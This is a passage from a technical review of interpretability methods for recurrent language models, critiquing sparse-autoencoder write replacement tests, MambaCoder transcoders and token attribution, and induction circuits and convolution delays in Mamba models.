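Deletion gives a squared distance of 1, so the atom is closer whenever r is between 0 and 2c. The better-aligned atoms in layer 9 typically have a cosine c of 0.26. At the best length, such an atom has a squared distance of 0.93, while a random atom of the same length has about 1.07. The aligned atom is therefore closest, followed by deletion and then the random atom. This matches the order Young observed, even though the aligned atom accounts for only 7% of the write's squared length.

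The head's average write might pass the same test if its writes have something in common, but Young reports no such control. The closest check compared the main direction of all writes with three chosen atoms and found cosines of at most 0.22 in absolute value. This suggests that those three atoms aren't just copies of the main direction, but it doesn't show how well that direction would work as a replacement. Inserting the average write, or a real write from another token, would show how much the result depends on choosing the right atom.

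Distance can't be the whole explanation, because atoms that hardly resemble the write also succeed. Young divides the 316 living atoms into 222 "registers", which align with the model's writes, and 94 "bundles", which don't. The success rate is 91.4% for registers and 89.0% for bundles, a difference that could easily be chance. By the formula above, a matrix that has a negative cosine with the write is always further from it than zero is. Yet the 26 tested atoms whose median cosine with the write was negative beat deletion on 91.5% of positions.

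These atoms may align better at the positions where they activate most strongly, or they may affect the output in a way that doesn't depend on resembling the write. Either way, a high success rate isn't evidence that an atom describes what the token wrote.

The atom's size mattered a lot for one of the bundles. At its learned activation, it beat deletion on about 93% of positions. When Young scaled it up to the length of the model's write, a size at which registers passed, its KL was 13 times that of deletion.

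A stricter standard is whether the model makes the same prediction after the replacement. In the broader test, replacing a write with a typical atom changed the most likely next token at 40% to 42% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% when the write was deleted, so the atoms are better than nothing but far from equivalent to the writes they replace.

### Training on states, testing on writes

The SAE learns to reconstruct a whole state, while the test uses one of its atoms as a single token's write. These tasks are similar only if the newest write makes up most of the state. Suppose all writes are perpendicular and of equal length. If the head halves its state at every token, the newest write accounts for 75% of the state's squared length. With a decay of 0.99, as in the earlier example, it accounts for only 2%. The strongest atom will then usually represent something stored many tokens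 earlier, and its activation will reflect the accumulation of many writes.

Results from a version of DeltaNet without decay give some support for this explanation. On one head, the best-aligned atoms had a median cosine of 0.997 with the writes, the highest Young measured, but the atoms beat deletion at only 48.3% of 395 positions. Young suggests that the atoms had learned the average direction of the writes, while the state depended on the accumulated history.

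Comparing success rates across the 15 heads of layer 9 would be a better test, because the heads share a model, layer and training recipe. If the mismatch matters, heads that forget quickly should have higher success rates. The layer computes its decay at every token, so researchers could compare decay with success rates without training anything new.

They could also train a dictionary on the writes themselves. This would match the replacement test, although it would no longer show what remains in memory. Rank-1 atoms might then be an inefficient choice. If a key combines two features and a value combines two others, the write is

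(k₁ + k₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₁v₂ᵀ + k₂v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ

Each pairing of a key feature with a value feature needs its own atom, so a dictionary would need 10,000 atoms to cover 100 key features and 100 value features that can combine freely. Two ordinary dictionaries, one for keys and one for values, would need 200 atoms in total.

### A flat SAE does equally well

The comparison with a flat SAE leaves open whether matrix-shaped atoms are needed. Young trained a flat SAE on the same head in layer 9, reduced its result to the closest rank-1 matrix (the top singular component), and used that matrix as the replacement. This replacement beat deletion on 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE.

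The main text describes the replacement as the top component of a flat atom, but the appendix describes it as the top component of the entire reconstructed state, scaled to the length of the model's write. If the appendix is right, the replacement is an approximation of the strongest pattern in the state, not a dictionary feature. A researcher could compute that pattern from the state without an SAE. Testing it directly would show whether either dictionary contributes to the result.

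Young attributes the tie to decay, which supposedly leaves the state dominated by one rank-1 pattern. But one component also dominated the state in the DeltaNet model without decay, where it held 97.8% of the variance, and replacement still failed.

WriteSAE did have an advantage on Mamba-2, where it beat deletion on 82.9% of positions and the flat method on 76.3%. On RWKV-7 the flat method was slightly ahead, at 47.8% against 45.3%. Both were below the 50% expected by chance.

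### Predicting the effect of an edit

Young also derives a formula for how adding an atom to the state changes the model's score (logit) for a given next token. The derivation works in five steps:

1. **Add the atom.** At token t₀, add ε u wᵀ to the state, where ε is a small number.
2. **Subtract the two runs.** Compare the edited run with the original. The layer makes the same later writes in both, so these cancel. The remaining difference D changes at each token s by D_s = α_s (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ) D_{s−1}.
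3. **Simplify.** Applied to the atom, the factor in brackets gives (u − β_s (k_s · u) k_s) wᵀ. If the later keys are nearly perpendicular to u, this is close to u wᵀ. Only the decay remains, so D_t ≈ ε G u wᵀ, where G is the product of all α_s from t₀ + 1 to t.
4. **Read the state.** The query q_t turns this difference into a change in the head's output: D_tᵀ q_t ≈ ε G (u · q_t) w.
5. **Follow it to the output.** For small changes, a matrix J approximates everything between the head and the final residual stream. The inner product with the output embedding e of a token then gives the change in its logit.

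The result is

change in logit ≈ ε G (u · q_t) (J w · e)

The query has to be paired with u, which takes the place of the key. Young's formula instead pairs the query with w and the output embedding with u. This mistake seems to come from mixing two conventions. Yang and colleagues, who introduced Gated DeltaNet, write v kᵀ to the state S and read from it with S q. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write k vᵀ and read with Sᵀ q. Both conventions are correct, but Young writes k vᵀ and reads with S q.

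Swapping u and w in the formula can give the wrong output. Suppose u = (1, 0), w = (0, 2), ε = 1, and one later token has a decay of 0.9, the query q_t = (0.5, 0) and a key perpendicular to u. The head's output changes by 0.9 × 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.9). With u and w swapped, the formula gives no change because w · q_t is zero.

Keys and values both have 128 dimensions in this model, so code would run without an error either way. The mistake may be only in the paper's notation, because the Mamba-2 version correctly puts the vector that reads the state in the key's place. The short form of the formula also omits J, which is needed because w has 128 numbers and e is as long as the residual vector.

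Young reports very different accuracy in different tests. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, and it is negative if they are worse than always predicting the average:

| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 atoms on 500 prompts, most likely tokens | 0.98 (median) |
| The same test, tokens ranked about 50th | About 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 2,000 edits at single positions | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.05 |
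| Mamba-2 | −0.07 |

The R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. According to the main text, the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted G by least squares, with a separate value for every combination of prompt, atom and token. If this is literally true, only the size of the edit varies within each fit, so a high R² would show little more than that doubling the edit doubles its effect. The appendix also describes G as independent of the token, which would make the test harder, but Young would still have fitted G to each prompt.

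The 2,000 single-position edits better show how the formula performs in use. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.6% of cases, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16.

Writing a correct direction into the state was sometimes enough to change the generated text. Young wrote a matrix designed to favour a target token into three consecutive states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, at three times the length of the model's own write. For targets initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of continuations containing the target from 33.3% to 100% across 300 trials, but targets from three other groups, with much lower initial ranks, never appeared. The value side of this matrix comes from the model's output weights, not from a dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about the dictionary's atoms. The same edit had no effect on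 Mamba-2, where the target appeared in none of 3,600 trials. In an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B that did use dictionary features, amplifying those associated with sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, but amplifying those associated with names had no effect on capitalised words.

### Results on other models, and the rank of a write

WriteSAE succeeded on the 0.8-billion-parameter model but not on the 4-billion-parameter version. Young chose the 20 atoms best aligned with the model's writes, which should have favoured the method, but these atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions. Young attributes this to training on states but testing on writes, and proposes adding a loss term that rewards alignment with the writes. The result contradicts the paper's claim elsewhere of a success rate above 89% for the whole Qwen3.5 range.

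On RWKV-7, the 45.3% comes from 6,591 positions. With that many, inserting an atom probably was slightly worse than writing nothing.

To explain the differences between architectures, Young proposes that atoms align better with writes of lower rank. The paper classifies the writes of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet as rank 1, those of RWKV-7 as rank 2, and those of Mamba-2 and gated linear attention (GLA) as updates to a diagonal state. The cosines below are medians for the atoms classed as registers:

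| Model | Write, as the paper classifies it | Cosine with the write | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Rank 1 | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Rank 1 | 0.152 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Rank 1 | 0.085 | Not reported |
| DeltaNet, no decay | Rank 1 | 0.997 (6 atoms) | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7 | Rank 2 | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2 | Diagonal | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| GLA | Diagonal | 0.110 | Not reported |

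Even with this classification, rank doesn't predict whether replacement works. Two of the three rank-1 models tested are at chance, while Mamba-2 succeeds almost as often as Qwen3.5-0.8B. Rank doesn't fully predict the cosines either, since GLA's is higher than Qwen3.5-27B's.

The classification conflicts with the original update rules. Dao and Gu give the write for one channel of Mamba-2 as B_t x_t, where x_t is a single number. All channels in a head share B_t, so their combined write is the outer product of B_t and the vector of inputs. This is a rank-1 matrix, and only the decay is diagonal.

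GLA, described in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also writes an outer product. It multiplies the old state entry by entry with a matrix of gates, then adds the outer product of a key and a value. The gates change how old content decays, but not the rank of what the new token adds.

The rank of RWKV-7's write depends on whether removing old content counts as part of the write. In the form that Boesch and Wee give, RWKV-7 adds a single outer product, v kᵀ, which has rank 1. The removal uses a separate key, so the removal and addition together can have rank 2. In Gated DeltaNet they share a key, and *SPARE* combines them into one rank-1 term, β (v − α S k) kᵀ.

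It is also unclear what the 88.1% measures, because Young describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. Young gives the size of the Mamba-2 head's state as 128 × 64, which isn't square, and describes replacing a "diagonal write" with a "diagonal atom" of the same length. The random control for the same model is an outer product, so the code may have inserted ordinary rank-1 matrices despite the description, but the paper doesn't make this clear. The test also differs from the main one on Qwen3.5 because it scales the atom to the length of the write. In the main test, the SAE's activation set the atom's size.

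If Mamba-2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet all write rank-1 matrices, rank can't explain why their atoms align so differently. The cause could be differences in the models' decay, size or training data, or in the number of active features, which was 32 for Qwen3.5 and 64 for the Mamba-2 and GLA dictionaries in the cosine comparison. Young also tested replacement on only one head of each model other than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so differences between heads could be responsible too.

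## Can features be traced from token to token through a recurrent layer?

Features can be traced from token to token in principle, because the output that a Mamba layer reads from its state splits exactly into one contribution per token. Turning those contributions into a chain of features is harder. The main attempt, MambaCoders, simplifies the convolution and the gate, and its published evidence covers one feature in a four-layer model. The best-documented path through a recurrent layer is a circuit in Mamba-130m, which researchers found by swapping activations between texts, not by using SAE features.

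### From SAEs to transcoders

An SAE shows which features are active but not how a layer computed them. Suppose an SAE before a feed-forward sublayer has a feature for Polish surnames, and removing that feature on one text switches off a feature after the sublayer. English surnames might also activate the later feature, or Polish surnames might not activate it in other texts. One test can't rule out either possibility, because the effect passes through many nonlinear neurons and can vary with the input.

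Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this example to motivate the *transcoder*. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict a sublayer's output from its input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here MLP(x) is the sublayer's true output, TC(x) is the prediction, and z holds the feature activations. Once transcoders replace the sublayers, the direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is:

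contribution = z_i (d_i · e_j)

The vector d_i is the earlier feature's atom, and e_j is the later feature's encoder direction. If z_i = 2 and d_i · e_j = 0.4, the earlier feature adds 0.8 to the later one's input. The inner product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, while z_i determines how much the connection contributes on a particular text.

In transformers, this gain doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

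Attention needs a second formula, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) also uses. This formula multiplies the attention weight between two tokens by the match between the later feature and what the head copies from the earlier token. It holds the weight fixed, so the result describes what the head moved but not why it attended to the earlier token.

### Why the whole Mamba block is the unit

In *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, Ruggeri adapts transcoders to Mamba. A transformer's attention and feed-forward sublayers each add their own output to the residual stream, so a transcoder can replace the feed-forward sublayer and leave attention unchanged. A Mamba block multiplies its readout by the gate before adding the result to the residual stream, so neither the readout nor the gate has a separate output to predict. A MambaCoder therefore predicts the whole block's output from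 the residual vector at the same token. The formula relating two features in different blocks is the same as for transformer transcoders.

This creates a problem that transcoders for feed-forward sublayers don't have. A feed-forward sublayer's output at a token depends only on its input at that token, but a Mamba block's output also depends on earlier tokens, which the MambaCoder doesn't receive. Suppose the same input vector occurs equally often in two contexts, and one number in the block's output is 3 in the first and −1 in the second. The best prediction is 1 in both cases, with a squared error of 4. Adding features can't reduce this error. In general, the lowest possible squared error is the variance in the block's output that remains once the current input is known.

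The first block is the extreme case because its input is only the embedding of the current token, so a MambaCoder there must give the same output for every occurrence of that token. Later blocks also receive context that earlier blocks have added to the residual stream. MambaCoders on these blocks can therefore have features that respond to context, but their predictions still miss whatever the block retrieves from its own state.

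Ruggeri acknowledges that in the last block the method can't tell whether information came from other tokens or was computed by the block at the current one. He considers this minor because most information moves between tokens earlier in the model, but he reports no reconstruction error for any block. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) accounts for imperfect transcoders by adding what they fail to predict to the circuit as a separate error node. Ruggeri's post describes no such step, so a large error in a MambaCoder's prediction could go unnoticed.

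A transcoder that received both the current input and the readout would avoid the problem, because the input determines the gate, and the gate and readout determine the block's output.

### Credit for an earlier token

To follow a feature back to an earlier token, Ruggeri uses the block's own recurrence instead of the MambaCoder. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, had already shown how to unroll it. For one channel with one state number, write the update and readout as:

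h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t c_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here c_t is the channel's input after the convolution, a_t is the decay, b_t sets how strongly the layer writes, and C_t sets how it reads. Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives:

h_1 = b_1 c_1

h_2 = a_2 b_1 c_1 + b_2 c_2

h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 c_1 + a_3 b_2 c_2 + b_3 c_3

Every write shrinks by the decay at each later token. The readout is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

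y_t = Σ α_{t,s} c_s, with α_{t,s} = C_t (a_{s+1} × … × a_t) b_s

The sum runs over all tokens s up to t, and the product is 1 when s = t. With 16 state numbers per channel, as in Mamba-130m, the weight is the sum of 16 such terms. It resembles an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the weights needn't add up to 1. Each channel has its own weights, so a block of Mamba-130m has 1,536 sets of weights. Ruggeri treats each channel as a head.

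For example, let the decays be a_2 = 0.5 and a_3 = 0.8, and let C_3 = 2:

| Token s | c_s | b_s | Decay since the write | Contribution to y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 × 1 × 4 = 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2.0 |

Running the recurrence directly gives states of 4, 3 and 3.4, and a readout of 2 × 3.4 = 6.8, which equals the sum of the three contributions. Each token's effect on a later feature is its contribution multiplied by the gate and by the weight that connects this channel to the feature. If the gate times the weight is 0.5, the three effects are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

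The post's formula differs from this derivation in two ways. First, its product starts at token s instead of s + 1, so each write is also multiplied by its own token's decay factor. With a_1 = 0.25, the contributions to y_3 would become 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, and the third token would wrongly rank first. The error is largest for the tokens a Mamba layer tends to store most strongly, because a large step size both strengthens the write and lowers the decay factor.

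The post's formula also omits the output projection, W_out. It multiplies channel h by entry h of the later feature's encoder direction, e_j, but Mamba-130m has 1,536 channels and e_j has only 768 entries. The correct weight is entry h of W_outᵀ e_j. These mistakes may be only in the write-up and not in the code.

Even the correct formula treats the decays and the read and write strengths as fixed, although the layer computes them from the text. It therefore leaves out the effect a word has by causing the layer to keep an earlier word in memory.

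### The convolution and the gate

The derivation covers only the state. To include the convolution and the gate, Ruggeri multiplies the traced vector by the ratio of each channel's activation after the operation to its activation before. Ruggeri calls this a "brute approximation" that holds when the state, not the convolution, does most of the mixing between tokens.

A ratio is exact for the gate once the gate's value is held fixed. That value should come from token t, where the block applies the gate to the readout, but the post's formula takes it from the earlier token s.

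The ratio method can attribute the convolution's output to the wrong token. Suppose a channel's value is 2 at the previous token and 1 at the current one, and the convolution weights them by 0.9 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, which the SiLU nonlinearity turns into 1.76. The ratio method multiplies the current token's value of 1 by 1.76, attributing the whole output to that token, although 90% of the sum came from the previous one.

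In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) keep a separate term for each token in the convolution's window and include the gate and the output projection. Their split can't be exact because SiLU is not additive. For example, SiLU(1.8) + SiLU(0.2) is about 1.65, but SiLU(2) is about 1.76. They found that applying SiLU to each term separately gave a smaller error than the alternatives they tried. Removing SiLU and retraining the model eliminated the error without hurting performance.

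The LaTIM paper tested its method on a copying task, where the correct source of each token is known. Average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the correct sources above other tokens, was 0.41 for a basic version of LaTIM on Mamba and 0.36 for the attention-like weights of Ali and colleagues. On Mamba-2, the same version of LaTIM scored 0.86 and the attention-like weights scored 0.49. The methods differ in more than the convolution, so LaTIM's higher scores can't be attributed to that alone.

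A researcher can also keep Ruggeri's idea of a ratio. SiLU(x) equals x times the sigmoid of x, so the researcher can hold the sigmoid at its observed value, here 0.88, and multiply each term of x by it. The previous token then contributes 1.58 and the current one 0.18, which add up to 1.76. Like fixing the attention weights, this ignores each token's influence on the value held fixed.

### The hunger feature

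Ruggeri demonstrates MambaCoders on a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited" and "happy". When the prompt begins with a sentence about eating toast for breakfast, the top prediction becomes "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 is strongly active at the last token.

Two interventions are evidence that this feature represents food and hunger. Activating it after "I'm so" changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". Activating it while the model continued "Once Upon a Time" produced stories about dinner, cooking and kitchens in all four examples shown. The feature's atom also lies near the embeddings of food words in a three-dimensional projection.

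The method traced the feature back to channel 920 in layer 0, and from there to the word "eat" earlier in the prompt. This path plausibly explains how the model carried information about food to the end of the sentence.

However, the interventions test only how the feature affects later predictions, not the path that activated it. Ruggeri reports no test that removes channel 920's contribution from "eat" and checks whether the feature switches off. The path has a score of 0.22, but it is unclear how much of the activation that explains without knowing the feature's total input. The post also doesn't compare the feature with randomly chosen ones or show what happens when the feature is removed. A single demonstration on a very small model doesn't show how often the method finds a correct path.

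### An induction circuit in Mamba-130m

Wang and colleagues' feature matching suggested that Mamba and Pythia share many features. They also studied how Mamba-130m performs *induction*, which means predicting that token B will follow token A because it did so earlier in the text. In transformers, one attention head typically copies information about A to B's position, and a second head uses it to find B when A appears again.

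They located the mechanism in Mamba by path patching. They ran the model on a text with A and B, then replaced one activation with its value from a text where one of the two tokens differed. The effect could reach the output through the rest of the network, except the states of other layers. They used 128 random sequences for each test and five distances between the two A's, from 8 to 128 tokens.

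B's logit, the model's score for that token, fell by 8.1 to 10.2 when the state of layer 17 (of layers 0 to 23) was replaced just before the second A. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 8 divides B's odds by about 3,000. Replacing layer 20's state lowered the logit by only 0.7 to 2.0. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but replacing layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, more than replacing layer 20's did.

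They then looked for the point at which the information enters layer 17's state:

| Activation replaced in layer 17 | Position | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| After the convolution, B changed | A or B | −0.01 to 0 |
| After the convolution, B changed | Token after B | −16.8 to −9.1 |
| Before the convolution, B changed | B | −15.2 to −9.1 |
| Before the convolution, B changed | Token after B | −0.1 to 0.3 |
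| Before the convolution, A changed | A | −11.4 to −8.3 |
| Before the convolution, A changed | B | −1.5 to 0.7 |

Information about A and B is still at their own positions before the convolution, but afterward the information that matters is at the token after B. The convolution's window covers four tokens, so at that position it can combine A and B, and the layer writes the result to its state. Replacing the convolution's input at the token after B had almost no effect, so an earlier layer can't have moved B there.

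The positions are consistent at all five distances, but the effect sizes are harder to interpret. At a distance of 32, replacing the one input after B lowered the logit by 16.8, while replacing the entire state that depends on it lowered the logit by only 8.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

This circuit consists of whole states and vectors, not features. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that they used their SAEs to investigate it, but none of the experiments they report involves an SAE feature. The result therefore shows where and when the information moves, but not which features carry it. They also acknowledge that their comparison with the transformer's circuit is qualitative.

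### The one-token delay

The same delay occurs in other tests. When Wang and colleagues gave Mamba-130m sentences about two people, each name entered the states at the token after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso established the delay in Mamba-370m, described earlier, by separately replacing the inputs to the convolution's four positions. When a name had several tokens, the delayed signal appeared after its first token.

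Neither group knows why the delay occurs, and recall doesn't require it. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) construct a simplified one-layer Mamba whose convolution covers only two tokens. The model combines B with the preceding A and stores the pair at B's own position.

The delay affects edits as well as feature labels. A residual-stream feature for Paris may be active at the name while the layer stores the name at the comma after it. A researcher who deleted the write at "Paris" might then see no effect and wrongly conclude that the layer didn't store the name. Labels for features trained after the convolution, or on individual writes, should consider the preceding three tokens as well as the current one. Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 also have a four-token convolution, but no published test appears to show whether they have the same delay.

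The delay also undermines the ratio method for the convolution. In the induction circuit, the unrolled recurrence could correctly identify the write at the token after B, but the ratio would then trace it to that token's own input, which has almost no effect on the answer, and miss both A and B. The convolution is essential in this circuit because it joins A and B before the state carries them forward.

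Small models trained from scratch also depend on the convolution. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba models to recall the value paired with a key. The models failed without a convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but succeeded once it covered two tokens. Only one of the trained models had a convolution that moved information about the key to the value's own position, where a circuit without a delay would put it.

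The convolution matters less in some other tasks. When Arora and colleagues used data in which a key and its value needn't be adjacent, Mamba could learn the task without a convolution, using a two-layer mechanism like the one in transformers. The ratio method may therefore work for only some circuits.

Two experiments could directly check the path from "eat" to the hunger feature. Replacing the vector after layer 0's convolution, first at "eat" and then at the next token, would show when the word enters the state. Replacing the inputs to the convolution one at a time would show whether the information comes from "eat" or from a neighbouring word.
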